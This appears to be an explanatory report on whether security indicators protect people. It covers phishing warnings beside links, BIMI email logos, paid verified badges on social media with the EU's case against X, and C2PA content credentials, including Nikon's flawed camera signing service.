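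A warning at the top of an email doesn't show the reader which part is dangerous. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) tested whether a warning works better beside the suspicious link. They asked 701 people on Mechanical Turk to go through ten emails and report whether the links worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link and impersonated Chase, Venmo and Yahoo.

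The researchers also tested forced attention, in which the mail program disables the link in the email and the reader must click the real web address inside the warning to continue. This is meant to get people to read the address.

| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner at the top of the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, appears when the pointer rests on it | 30.4% |
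| Beside the link, always visible, forced attention | 15.6% |
| Full-page browser warning after the click | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, appears under the pointer, forced attention | 8.7% |

Moving the warning from the banner to the link lowered clicks by 10 to 14 points. Forcing people to pay attention to the warning lowered clicks by about another 20 points, while keeping it always visible made little difference. People who saw the banner hovered over phishing links more often and for longer than people who saw the warning at the link. They seem to have been searching for the dangerous link, but they still clicked more.

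Warnings did not change how often people clicked on genuine links. But the task encouraged clicking, so click rates were much higher than they would be in an ordinary inbox. The task also made the full-page browser warning look more effective, because someone who only has to report whether a link works has little reason to go past a page that blocks it.

Every warning in the experiment was correct, but real warnings are sometimes wrong. The paper cites estimates of 269 billion emails a day, one in 2,000 of them phishing, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.35% of genuine items. On these figures, the detector would put false warnings on about 3.6 billion emails a day, or roughly 27 for every phishing email. The paper gives a total of 1.8 million because it applies the error rate to the phishing emails instead of the genuine ones. Current filters may be far more accurate, but genuine mail is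 so common that even a small error rate produces many false warnings.

In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues gave each of 1,320 people an inbox of 15 emails, with three phishing links and one genuine link that the software wrongly flagged. All the warnings appeared at the link. The researchers varied forced attention, which they now called focused attention, and added a delay of up to five seconds before the link would work.

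People clicked on 87.5% of phishing links without a warning and 43.9% with one. Focused attention lowered the rate from 49.2% to 38.5%, and a delay lowered it from 50.5% to 42.2%. The length of the delay didn't matter in the main comparison. People did not rate either restriction as more intrusive than an ordinary warning.

The false warning also deterred people from clicking. With focused attention, they clicked on 32.8% of the genuine links that carried one, slightly less than the 38.5% for phishing links. The comparison is rough because the false warning always came after the three correct ones. Still, people seem to have obeyed the warning without using the address to decide whether it was right. They avoided more fakes, but there is no sign that they got better at telling flagged fakes from flagged genuine links.

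Participants' reactions to the addresses support this interpretation. The warning showed the link's real destination, which was sometimes a string of random letters and sometimes a plausible address such as `westernunion-pay.com`. People who saw a warning clicked on 41.0% of the random addresses and 44.5% of those that contained the brand's name. One participant found the Western Union address suspicious but added, "for all I know, that's their actual website". As with AT&T's real login page, people who read the address correctly still needed to know which one the company used.

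Forced attention worked much better in the earlier experiment, where the comparable version let through 8.7% of clicks. The wording may be one reason, since the earlier warning was headed "Fake Website, Don't Click!" and the later one "This link might be dangerous!" However, the emails, participants and instructions also differed. In the follow-up, 59% of people said they had clicked because it felt safe in a study, and 131 mentioned trusting the warnings less after flagged links led to real websites.

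### Warnings at work over 15 months

The strongest evidence that email warnings change behaviour comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study at a firm of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the firm sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. It randomly assigned them to see no warning, a short warning that the email looked suspicious, or a detailed one that also gave reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address. Both warnings looked like the standard ones in Outlook, the company's email program.

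| | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,964 | 1,427 | 1,289 |
| Approximate clicks per 100 emails | 10.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Entered a password or enabled a malicious attachment | 2,994 | 998 | 893 |

The short warning cut clicks by 64% and the more dangerous actions by 67%. The extra explanation made no statistically reliable difference. That fits the follow-up link experiment, in which people seemed to respond more to the warning itself than to the evidence in it.

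The main weakness is that the company put these warnings only on the simulated phishing emails, not on genuine emails that its filter found suspicious. Employees could learn that a warning always meant a fake, or even a company exercise, and the experiment can't show how they would react after months of false alarms. So the 67% is probably too high for an ordinary workplace, where warnings also appear on invoices and newsletters. The company also did not check whether the passwords were real, so some people may have entered fake ones.

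Even so, the experiment measured behaviour during normal work, and the difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. Hu and Wang's warning reduced clicks by about 31% among all recipients, less than half the reduction at the company, but their sample was small enough that the true effects could be similar. The company's employees also saw their warning up to eight times, while Hu and Wang's participants saw theirs once.

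The same experiment found that reassurance can lead people to click more. The company sent a random half of the employees to a training page whenever they fell for a simulated attack. This half clicked 3,593 times over the 15 months, compared with 3,087 for the others. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe. The training was voluntary, so the result is only weak evidence about compulsory courses.

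### Logos and checkmarks for verified senders

Warnings are negative indicators, which mark mail that failed a check. BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification) is a positive one, which shows a company's logo beside mail that passed. DigiCert (2026), a company that sells the necessary certificates, lists three requirements:

1. The company sets its DMARC policy to "quarantine" or "reject".
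2. It publishes a record that points to its logo file.
3. For most major inboxes, it gets a Verified Mark Certificate, for which a certificate authority confirms that the company owns the logo as a trademark.

Gmail, Yahoo and Apple Mail then show the logo beside the company's authenticated messages. Gmail later added a blue checkmark, and a year after that Google introduced a second kind of certificate, according to CMSWire's *Verified Emails With BIMI*. The new Common Mark Certificate is for logos that aren't registered trademarks. Digital Watch's *Google adds clever email safety feature* names Bank of America as an early adopter.

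BIMI covers a gap in DMARC. The owner of `northfield-alerts.example` can pass every domain check, but the certificate authority should refuse to certify Northfield's trademark for them. This trademark check protects people much more than the price does. Ullrich put the price at $1,000 to $1,500 a year in 2022, plus about $500 for a company without a trademark.

But Dana benefits only if she notices that the logo is missing. When Chrome hid company names, users behaved almost exactly as before. The impostor can also paste the bank's logo into the body of the email, where no mail service checks it. Dana may not know that only the logo beside the sender's name is verified.

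A missing logo is also weak evidence that an email is fake while most companies don't have one. Washinmura (2026) reports that only 16.3% of senders in a June 2026 survey by the Japanese company GMO Brand Security had adopted BIMI. If that figure held for all genuine mail and no fakes had a certified logo, a missing logo would multiply the odds that a message was fake by only 1/0.837, or about 1.2. A missing logo would be much more informative for a bank that always shows one, if customers remembered that it does.

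Adoption across the whole web looks far lower. An earlier study, *A First Look at Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI)*, found BIMI records on 3,538 of the million most popular domains. Only 11% of these, or roughly 390, had both a valid logo and a valid certificate. The study found no attacks that exploited BIMI, perhaps because the system is secure or because so few people would have been looking for the logo. The two adoption figures are hard to compare because GMO surveyed companies that send email, while the study included popular domains that may send none.

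### Surveys by companies that sell certificates

It is hard to find independent tests of whether BIMI logos or Gmail's checkmark make people less likely to fall for phishing. The best-known figures come from DigiCert's *Survey Results Report*, for which a research firm questioned 5,000 adults in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Of those adults, 86% said they would feel safer if an independent authority had verified a logo, and 64% said they would be more likely to click links in an email or act on it if it displayed the sender's official logo.

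These answers are weak evidence of protection. The survey didn't include a fake email, so it can't measure how well people tell real emails from fake ones. The questions also described the logo as official or verified, but people reading their own email have to work that out. Another question asked people to imagine that they could trust an email "100 percent", and 86% said they would be more likely to click, reply or buy.

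For each question, the report also publishes only the "one strongest number" that supports verified logos, so readers can't see how many people gave other answers. In one summary less favorable to logos, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to believe that an email with an official logo was authentic, and the most common answer was the neutral 5 (35%). Most people (85%) felt very or quite confident that they could spot a fake email, but experiments have repeatedly found this kind of confidence unreliable.

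In *Fake Deals or Real Brands* (2025), its press release about the survey, DigiCert nevertheless claimed that the results show verified brand identities protect consumers from phishing.

Other sellers have measured how logos affect interest in genuine email. In GMO Brand Security's *One in Two Users Receive Spoofing Emails Monthly* (2026), 55.7% of recipients said a logo influences whether they open an email. Red Sift, which sells software for managing these logos, compared two US investment firms in *Consumer interaction with visual brands in email*. One firm's share of opened emails rose 6% when it displayed a logo, while its competitor's fell 10%. Like the extra sales from website seals, this result is not evidence that logos make recipients safer.

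A mail service could settle the question with a field experiment like Chrome's. It would hide certified logos from a random half of its users for several months, then send all of them simulated phishing emails from lookalike domains, posing as companies whose logos normally appear in their inboxes. If the logos protect people, the users who kept seeing them should enter fewer passwords on the fake pages the emails link to.

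## Do verified badges on social media change whom people believe?

Badges make little difference to how credible people find a stranger's post, but researchers have hardly tested the more dangerous case, in which an impostor uses a famous name. Twitter, now called X, introduced verified badges in 2009 after a rise in impostor accounts, and other platforms copied the idea and the checkmark. Unlike verified logos in email, badges have been tested in several randomised experiments by researchers with no commercial interest in the results.

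### What each kind of badge proves

A verified badge means that an account has met its platform's conditions, which vary. Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, tracked the verification rules of eight platforms from April 2022 to August 2023. At the start, all eight gave badges only to well-known people and organisations, free of charge. By the end, four had changed their conditions.

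| Conditions | Example | What the badge proves |
|---|---|---|
| Fame and an identity document | Twitter until November 2022 | The account belongs to the well-known person or organisation it names |
| An identity document and a monthly fee | Facebook and Instagram since February 2023 | The holder's name matches a document |
| A phone number and a monthly fee | Twitter since December 2022 | Somebody paid and controls a phone number |
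| An identity document or proof of employment, free of charge | LinkedIn since April 2023 | Who the holder is, or that they can use a company's email or login system |

Someone who shares a celebrity's name could honestly meet the conditions in the second row, just as a researcher once obtained a valid certificate for his own company called "Stripe, Inc". YouTube doesn't routinely ask for documents. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 100,000 subscribers among YouTube's conditions, so the YouTube badge is mainly evidence of popularity.

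At best, these badges establish authenticity, not credibility.

### Posts by strangers

The largest experiment on badges found no reliable effect. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) showed each participant one tweet from an invented account, such as a restaurant review by "The Food Critic" or a warning about coffee by "Mark Shields, MD". The tweet had Twitter's checkmark, the words "Verified account" or no mark. Participants said whether the tweet made them more or less likely to act, for example by eating at the restaurant. The researchers found no effect among 748 people in 2017, so they repeated the experiment a year later with 2,041.

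In the second experiment, 53.1% of people who saw the checkmark said they were more likely to act on the tweet, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no mark. The checkmark multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), which is compatible with anything from a drop of about three percentage points to a rise of about seven. Willingness to share the tweet did not depend on the mark either.

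When people in Vaidya and colleagues' study explained their answers, 71% mentioned the tweet's content and only 1.4% mentioned the badge. In an earlier questionnaire by other researchers, however, people named the badge as an important sign of credibility. That questionnaire was about tweets in general, while Vaidya and colleagues asked about one tweet before drawing attention to the badge.

Many people may not have noticed the badge. Participants were later shown two versions of their tweet and asked which one they had seen. Of those who had seen the checkmark, 52.9% chose correctly with at least some confidence. The researchers conclude that a majority noticed whether there was a mark, but some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since there were only two options.

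In August 2023, Neely and Witkowski showed 534 social media users in Florida two real posts on X by medical experts, one about COVID-19 vaccines and one about measles vaccines (*Social Media Authentication and Users’ Assessments of Health Information*, 2024). For each post, a random half saw the original with its badge, and the rest saw a copy with the badge edited out. The badge did not reliably change whether people thought the posts were accurate, or whether they said they would repost them or follow the author.

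With about 267 people per version, this study could easily have missed a difference of up to eight points. Politics mattered far more than the badge, as registered Republicans had about 83% lower odds of judging the measles post accurate. X had been selling badges for months before the study, so some participants may have had good reason to ignore them.

In July 2025 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published a trial of how people responded to posts from verified and unverified accounts. *User ID verification* (2025) reports that fewer than half of the participants noticed the blue tick, and that it made little difference to how they responded to general content. They were more likely to follow accounts that posted about politics if those accounts were verified, but following an account shows interest in it, not necessarily belief in its posts. The trial also compared several actions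 and types of content, so a single positive result could be due to chance.

### Badges that name an employer

A badge could confirm what a person does instead of who they are. A stranger's confirmed name is of little use to someone reading medical advice, but a confirmed job at a hospital might help. *Virtual lab coats* (Geels, Graßl and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in two online experiments in the UK. Participants saw one post by an unknown author with no badge, an identity badge or a badge confirming a medical credential. The post was about either health or an unrelated topic, which was grocery prices in the first experiment and the hacking of connected cars in the second.

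People rated the post and its author twice, first on sight and again after the researchers explained what the badges meant. The table shows how much each badge changed belief in the post compared with no badge. The scale is logarithmic, so 0 means no difference and 0.7 means roughly double the odds of a higher rating.

| | Experiment 1, first sight | Experiment 1, after explanation | Experiment 2, first sight | Experiment 2, after explanation |
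|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical badge, health post | 1.00 | 3.01 | 0.09 (unclear) | 2.01 |
| Medical badge, unrelated post | 0.68 | about 2.1 | 0.24 (unclear) | 1.62 |
| Identity badge, average of both posts | 0.35 (unclear) | 1.26 | −0.22 (unclear) | 1.17 |

The paper gives the second figure in the second row as 2.66, which is also the upper end of its interval (1.54 to 2.66), so the correct estimate is probably about 2.1.

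In the first experiment, with 525 people in August 2021, a claim about grocery bills was more believable when it came from someone with a job at a hospital. The researchers call this the "virtual lab coat effect". The second experiment, in December 2022, did not appear to reproduce the effect at first, and the researchers could analyse only 491 of the 590 people they recruited. The difference could be because the posts no longer looked like tweets, or because Twitter's paid badges were being widely covered in the news.

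The effect reappeared after people read the explanation. This casts doubt on the hope that better education will make badges safer, because people who knew exactly what the badge certified still treated it as a reason to believe claims on unrelated subjects. However, the explanation also revealed what the study was about, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

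The researchers also report that the gaps after the explanation often came from lower ratings for posts without a badge. The posts were worded the same in every group, so these people had become warier of unverified strangers, not better at telling true from false.

Geels and colleagues also dispute the earlier finding that badges have no effect. They point out that failing to detect an effect does not prove there isn't one, and that willingness to act on or share a post is a poor measure of belief. In their first experiment, an identity badge made the health post more believable even at first sight, but in their second it did not. The evidence on identity badges for strangers therefore remains mixed, and any effect at first sight is probably small.

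### Two accounts that contradict each other

Badges matter more when people must choose between accounts. Powers and colleagues asked 1,600 US adults to compare two contradictory posts. In one pair, both accounts claimed to be the police department of Sherling, an invented place. One announced a bomb threat in the shopping area, and the other called such reports false. In the other pair, two invented doctors disagreed about the risks of coffee. The researchers randomly chose which account in each pair got the badge.

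- 43.9% thought the account with the badge was more likely to be right.
- 32.1% thought either could be right.
- 24.1% favoured the account without the badge.

If the badge had no effect, the two accounts should have attracted equal shares, so the 20-point gap is good evidence that it influenced people. Among those who took a side, 65% chose the account with the badge. The researchers describe this as a best case, because few people see rival posts side by side and study them carefully. The two accounts also looked alike, which left people with little else to judge by.

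Powers and colleagues treat "either" as the correct answer, since a verified account can post falsehoods. This makes sense for the pair of doctors but less sense for the pair of police accounts. Two accounts that claim to be the same police department and contradict each other can't both be genuine, and a badge based on an identity check would be good evidence of which one is. People relied on the badge more in the police pair, where the odds of favouring the badged account were 1.56 times as high as for the doctors.

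People gave badges about the same weight whatever the platform had checked. Half the participants saw posts that looked like tweets and half saw Facebook posts. The badged account was the favourite of 43.8% of the Twitter group and 44.0% of the Facebook group, although Facebook required an identity document for verification and Twitter required only a phone number.

The researchers then gave each participant an invented set of rules for the badge and asked again. When the rules required only a confirmed phone number or email address, 72% now favoured the badged account, compared with 78% when they required a government document. Limiting badges to well-known accounts had a larger effect (81%, compared with 69% when anyone could apply). A fee made no reliable difference to belief, but only 43% found a paid badge acceptable, compared with 64% for a free one.

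All these shares are far above the original 43.9%, largely because the questions in between had drawn attention to the badge. The researchers warn that an impostor could get the same effect by pointing to its own badge.

### What people think a badge means

Most people understand what a badge is supposed to mean but know less about what a particular platform checks. In January 2023, Xiao and colleagues asked 299 US adults what a badge meant to them. About 61% wrote that the platform had confirmed the account holder's identity, and only 7% mentioned credibility or factual reliability. In Vaidya and colleagues' second experiment, 74% of participants defined the badge correctly.

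The table compares what people believed about two platforms in Xiao and colleagues' survey and in Powers and colleagues' later one.

| Belief | Xiao and colleagues | Powers and colleagues | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter confirms identity | 52% | 25% | No |
| Twitter's badge costs money | 57% | 56% | Yes |
| Facebook confirms identity | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| Facebook's badge costs money | 9% | 10% | Not in the first survey, but yes by the second |

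People's understanding of Twitter may have improved between the surveys, but the drop from 52% to 25% exaggerates the change. Xiao and colleagues let people tick conditions from a list, while Powers and colleagues had them describe the conditions in their own words, which makes people less likely to mention any given condition. In the first survey, about 88% of participants also failed a question meant to catch careless answers, which the researchers blame on its confusing wording.

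Facebook's switch to paid badges received much less news coverage than Twitter's, and hardly anyone knew about it. Few people understood Twitter's newer badge colours for organisations either. In Xiao and colleagues' survey, 80% did not know what a gold checkmark meant, and 87% did not know about the grey one for governments.

When the researchers described Twitter's new conditions for a badge without naming the platform, 56% of participants called them insufficient. Participants wanted an identity check, and about half believed Twitter still did one.

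### When Twitter sold its badge

Twitter's change of policy resembles a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that alters one condition and leaves others much as they were. The checkmark looked the same, but its meaning changed within weeks of Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022:

1. On 9 November, Twitter began selling the badge to any user for $8 a month, without an identity check.
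2. On 11 November, it paused sales after verified impostors had appeared.
3. On 12 December, it resumed sales and required a working phone number and 30 days of activity.
4. It kept the old badges until 1 April 2023. In the meantime, readers could not tell old from new on an individual post and had to open the account's profile.

The best-known impostor account used the name of the drug company Eli Lilly and the handle @EliLillyandCo. It announced that insulin was now free, partly to satirize its price. Twitter took the account down about eight hours later, and by then the company's market value had dropped by billions of dollars. Geels and colleagues attribute the fall in impersonated companies' share prices to the fake posts, but Xiao and colleagues say the causal link is hard to establish.

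The phone requirement didn't stop a Washington Post journalist from getting a badge in Senator Ed Markey's name. The journalist changed the username of an existing account to @SenatorEdMarkey and bought a temporary phone number. For any sizeable fraud, the $8 fee is also far too low to meet the cost condition for a reliable signal.

Both stories show that impersonation was possible, but not how many people were fooled or whether they would have believed the same post without a badge. No one randomly varied the badge on the fake accounts, and the share price reflects the reactions of investors, not of patients who needed insulin.

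Xiao and colleagues measured who bought badges. They took a random sample of 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022 and recorded the status of the accounts behind them before the change and again in January 2023, which left 2.85 million accounts. About 23,300 of these had bought their first badge, while roughly 20,200 still had a blue checkmark earned under the old rules. Just over half of the blue checkmarks in the sample therefore belonged to accounts that had never passed the old check. The sample favours accounts that tweet often, so the share across all of Twitter may differ.

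The researchers also classified a few hundred accounts by hand. Journalists ran 36% of the accounts with old badges but fewer than 1% of those with bought ones. Buyers were significantly more likely than either old badge holders or randomly chosen accounts to promote a particular cryptocurrency or digital collectible. The researchers suggest that promoters bought badges to look legitimate. Motives can't be determined from the data, but the pattern resembles the adverse selection that Edelman found among websites with TRUSTe's seal.

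From January 2023, Twitter also prioritized posts by verified accounts, so a bought badge could extend an account's reach even if no reader noticed the badge. Buarque (2025), of the London School of Economics, found that verified accounts on X were pivotal in spreading content that incited the anti-migrant and anti-Muslim riots in the UK in summer 2024. Those accounts openly spoke for themselves, so her evidence is about amplification rather than impersonation.

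### The European Commission's case against X

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of the three breaches was that the blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were certified (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission considered users more exposed to scams as a result, including impersonation fraud (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The fine also covered a breach concerning X's register of advertisements.

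The consumer organisation BEUC attributes the problem to the badge having two meanings, because many people still associate it with Twitter's old checks. The surveys support this explanation for early 2023, when about half of respondents believed that Twitter confirmed identities.

On 15 July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed measures to remedy the breaches (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026), but X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it was ready to defend its position (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

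The Commission's finding is a legal judgement about a deceptive design, not an estimate of how many people lost money to impostors with verified badges. A public count of such cases is hard to find.

### Identity checks and what people post

An identity check may also change how the verified person behaves. According to Gizmodo, the study *Cure or Poison?* found that verified users posted less fake news if the platform checked their identity without displaying a badge, presumably because they knew that someone could trace their posts to them. The improvement disappeared when the badge was visible.

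One possible explanation is that a badge gives users an audience or a status that offsets their fear of being traced. The result suggests that platforms could benefit from identity checks that readers never see. But it concerns false stories that people posted under their own identities, so it can't show whether a check would deter an impostor, who would have to pass it under a false name.

The UK is now deciding how a much wider scheme should work. Under the Online Safety Act, the largest platforms would have to offer every adult user in the UK the option to verify their identity (LexBlog, 2026). Ofcom consulted on draft guidance from 10 July to 2 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications opened consultation on draft user identity verification guidance*, 2026).

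In a survey by the campaign group Clean Up The Internet, 78% of people said that seeing which accounts were verified would help them avoid scams. Ofcom's trial gives reason to doubt this, because most participants didn't notice the tick. If verification is optional and many honest users go without it, a missing badge is also little evidence of impersonation, just as a missing logo is in email, where logos are rare.

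### Why a famous name is different

Nearly all the experiments used invented accounts so that familiarity with the author could not distort the results. Vaidya and colleagues warn that badges might have more effect on posts from people or organisations that users know. A simple model shows how their result could hold for strangers even if badges have a large effect on whether users believe posts from a bank they know.

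Suppose Dana complains about Northfield Bank on X, and an account called "Northfield Help" replies with a link. Let q be the chance, in her view, that the account is what it claims to be. She follows the link with probability T if she is sure it is and F if she is sure it isn't. Overall, she follows it with probability

qT + (1 − q)F

A badge that raises q by Δq therefore raises this probability by Δq(T − F). The table applies the formula to Northfield and to a stranger who recommends a restaurant, where the action is visiting the restaurant. All the figures are invented.

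| | Stranger | Northfield Bank |
|---|---|---|
| T, acts if sure the account is genuine | 50% | 80% |
| F, acts if sure it is not | 45% | 5% |
| Acts without a badge (q = 0.3) | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| Acts with a badge (q = 0.9) | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| Effect of the badge | 3 points | 45 points |

The badge is equally convincing in both columns. It hardly matters for the stranger because Dana has no reason to care whether "The Food Critic" is genuine. An effect of three points would be almost undetectable in the experiments with invented accounts. For the bank, the badge lets the account benefit from trust that Dana built up over years. People already trusted hospitals, which could also explain why a hospital's name made an unknown author more believable in the first "virtual lab coat" experiment.

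The 45 points help Dana recognise genuine replies if only the real bank can get the badge, but an impostor can gain them too if anyone can buy it.

The badge's effect in the model could also be much smaller. Dana may accept the account because of its name and logo alone, as many people did with copied web pages. If q is already 0.85 without a badge, raising it to 0.9 adds only about four points. The fake Eli Lilly account is consistent with either a large or a small effect, since nobody knows how many readers would have believed it without the checkmark. The Sherling police experiment comes closest to a test, because both accounts claimed the same identity, but no participant had any history with that department. Measuring q would take an experiment with names that people already know and trust.

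## How do content credentials work, and what do they prove?

A content credential is a signed record attached to a file. A verified badge, by contrast, belongs to an account, so a photograph loses it when someone copies the picture and posts it elsewhere. A valid credential proves who signed a photograph and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the caption matches the photograph or that the signer is honest. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

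### From the camera to the reader

In an invented example, Lena, a photographer for a newspaper called the Harbour Post, takes a picture of a long queue outside a branch of Northfield Bank. Her camera supports content credentials, and the picture goes through six steps before Dana sees it:

1. The camera records assertions, which are statements about the picture. C2PA (2025) requires at least two. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains the file's hash, a code computed from its contents.
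2. The camera ties the assertions together in a claim and signs the claim with its secret key. The assertions, the claim and the signature form a manifest, which is the technical name for a content credential.
3. An online time-stamp authority adds a dated token, which shows that the picture and its manifest existed at that moment. A camera without a connection can get the token later, but only until its certificate expires.
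4. An editor at the Post crops the picture. The old hash no longer matches, so the editing software writes and signs a new manifest with a new hash. It records the crop as an action and Lena's original as an "ingredient".
5. The Post adds an identity assertion, signed with its own certificate, which names it as the publisher.
6. Dana's software checks the signatures, the certificates and the hash.

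The hash ties the record to one file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns any file into a 64-character code. The code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of Lena's picture also produces a different code, so an impostor who swaps the name above the bank's door in it can't keep the old signature.

The camera or editing program signs the manifest, though Dana might expect the newspaper to. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers whose certificates software can accept for identity assertions. It does not judge the quality or truth of what they publish (IPTC, 2026).

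The record often doesn't go back to the camera. A manifest can reveal where and when Lena was working, and few tools can yet remove only those details. IPTC therefore advises publishers to remove every earlier manifest and attach a new one when they publish. This protects photographers and sources, but Dana then has to trust the newspaper because the camera's record is gone.

### Certificates and the trust list

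Dana's software uses a certificate to identify whose key made each signature, as it does for websites. But C2PA requires more from applicants than proof that they control a domain. A manufacturer has to show how its product protects the signing key and the data it signs, and the certificate records a security level based on that evidence.

The trust list names the certificate authorities that meet C2PA's rules. C2PA manages it through a Conformance Program, which also tests products and publishes a list of those that pass. The program opened in June 2025, according to Kaye and Dixon's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. An impostor can still make a key and write a certificate for it, but Dana's software should report the signer as untrusted.

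Under C2PA's design guidance, a manifest is well-formed if it follows the rules and its hash matches the file, valid if its signature also passes, and trusted if the signer is also on a trust list that the software supports.

| Result | Likely cause | What C2PA recommends showing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed, valid and trusted | Everything passed | The credential, with no extra tick |
| Not trusted | The signer is not on a supported list | The credential, with a warning that the software can't verify the signer |
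| Not valid | The certificate expired | An error message at every level of detail |
| Not well-formed | Someone altered the manifest or the file | Nothing, or a message that there is a problem |

The guidance is inconsistent about a common case. If someone lightens Lena's picture in an app that doesn't support credentials, the hash stops matching, which should put the manifest in the last row. But elsewhere C2PA suggests that software could still show the camera's credential with a warning about incomplete provenance. The choice matters because the hash fails to match in the same way whether the edit was a harmless touch-up or a swapped face.

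### What a valid credential proves

If the people in Lena's picture were queuing for free concert tickets and the Post captioned it "Savers rush to withdraw their money", the credential would still pass every check.

| Dana's question | What a valid and trusted credential tells her |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since the last signature? | No |
| Which camera or program signed it? | The one that the certificate names |
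| Did the Harbour Post publish it? | Yes, if it includes the Post's identity assertion |
| Was there a real queue? | Not certain, because a camera can photograph a screen or a staged scene |
| Were people withdrawing their savings? | Nothing |
| Is the Post honest? | Nothing |

The Post can sign the caption too. Its signature would prove that the Post wrote the caption, which would be useful if the newspaper later denied it, but it wouldn't prove that the caption is accurate. C2PA accepts this limit and describes credentials as a complement to fact-checking. IPTC says that software reading a credential doesn't analyse the picture for signs of AI, so it can't identify an AI-made image that has no credential.

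The signed details also differ in reliability. A camera may record its own location, or a person may type one in afterwards, and the same signature can cover both. C2PA asks designers to label the source of such details, for example with "Recorded by the capture device" or "Entered by the creator".

Credentials protect against impersonation more than against falsehood. An impostor can copy the Post's logo and layout and invent a picture of a bank on fire, but can't sign it as the Post without the newspaper's key. The signature helps Dana only if she or her software checks for it.

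### Four levels of display

C2PA recommends four levels of detail, so that casual readers see little and investigators can see everything:

- **Level 1** is a small mark showing that the file has a credential, usually a pin with the letters "cr".
- **Level 2** is a short summary that names the signer and gives the time and the way in which the file began.
- **Level 3** is the full history, with edits and earlier versions.
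- **Level 4** is the complete technical record, which journalists, forensic experts and lawyers usually open in a separate tool.

Anyone can draw the pin, so C2PA advises against placing it directly on a picture, where an impostor could paste a copy. It does accept an icon that appears when the pointer rests on the picture. LinkedIn puts the pin in the top left corner of the image, according to IPTC. Better placement would not help on a website that an impostor controls, because the impostor could draw the pin beside the picture and add a false summary. Dana would need to check the picture with software outside the page, such as a browser extension or a separate checking site.

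In July 2026, most readers did not even see the pin unless they had installed an extension or used one of the few sites that show it.

### Nikon's suspended signing service

A credential can pass every check and still be wrong if the signing device has a flaw. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced an update for its Z6III camera that added signed credentials through a new Authenticity Service. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

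The photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the Nikon Z6 III sign a picture taken with a different, uncertified camera. In the following weeks, he also got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The certificate and signature were genuine, and the hash matched the file, but nothing in the file could show a reader that the camera had never captured the image.

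The flaw was also hard to contain. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but owners who already had one could keep signing pictures until they next connected the camera to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued, which also cancelled the credentials on its customers' genuine pictures.

The pug picture still passed, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made a tool check for them, the picture failed, as it should. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites kept accepting the falsified images. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could and asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the revocation check automatic.

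C2PA published a general reply to its critics the same month. It makes four points that bear on a case like Nikon's:

- The standard defines what a camera must do, and a product that implements it wrongly won't produce credentials as intended.
- The Conformance Program tests products before they join the official list.
- Certificates record a security level, so that software can treat a weakly protected device with more caution.
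- The standard recommends storing the certificate's status in the manifest, so that software can see whether the authority had revoked it.

The distinction between the standard and the product is fair, since nobody broke the signature itself. But Dana sees only the result and can't tell which one failed. Storing the certificate's status at signing would help little against a flaw like Nikon's, because that record can't include a later revocation.

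Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the specifications themselves are at fault. They analysed C2PA's core protocols with formal methods, which test mathematically whether a protocol achieves its security goals. They concluded that C2PA does not achieve the goals it claims and is unreliable for high-stakes uses. IPTC says recent versions have fixed the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure time stamps.

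C2PA and IPTC also cite reviews by the US standards agency NIST and by the intelligence agencies of five countries. The agencies' paper, the US Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials*, encourages organisations to start preparing to use credentials, so it is weaker evidence of security than an attempt to find security flaws in the protocol.

### Why cameras are harder to trust than data centres

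Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the limits of credentials in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. They consider high confidence impossible when the record is added by an ordinary offline device, such as a conventional camera. A company running a signing service in a data centre has good reason to keep the software safe, but the owner of a personal computer can replace or alter any program on it. Special hardware can stop someone from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it.

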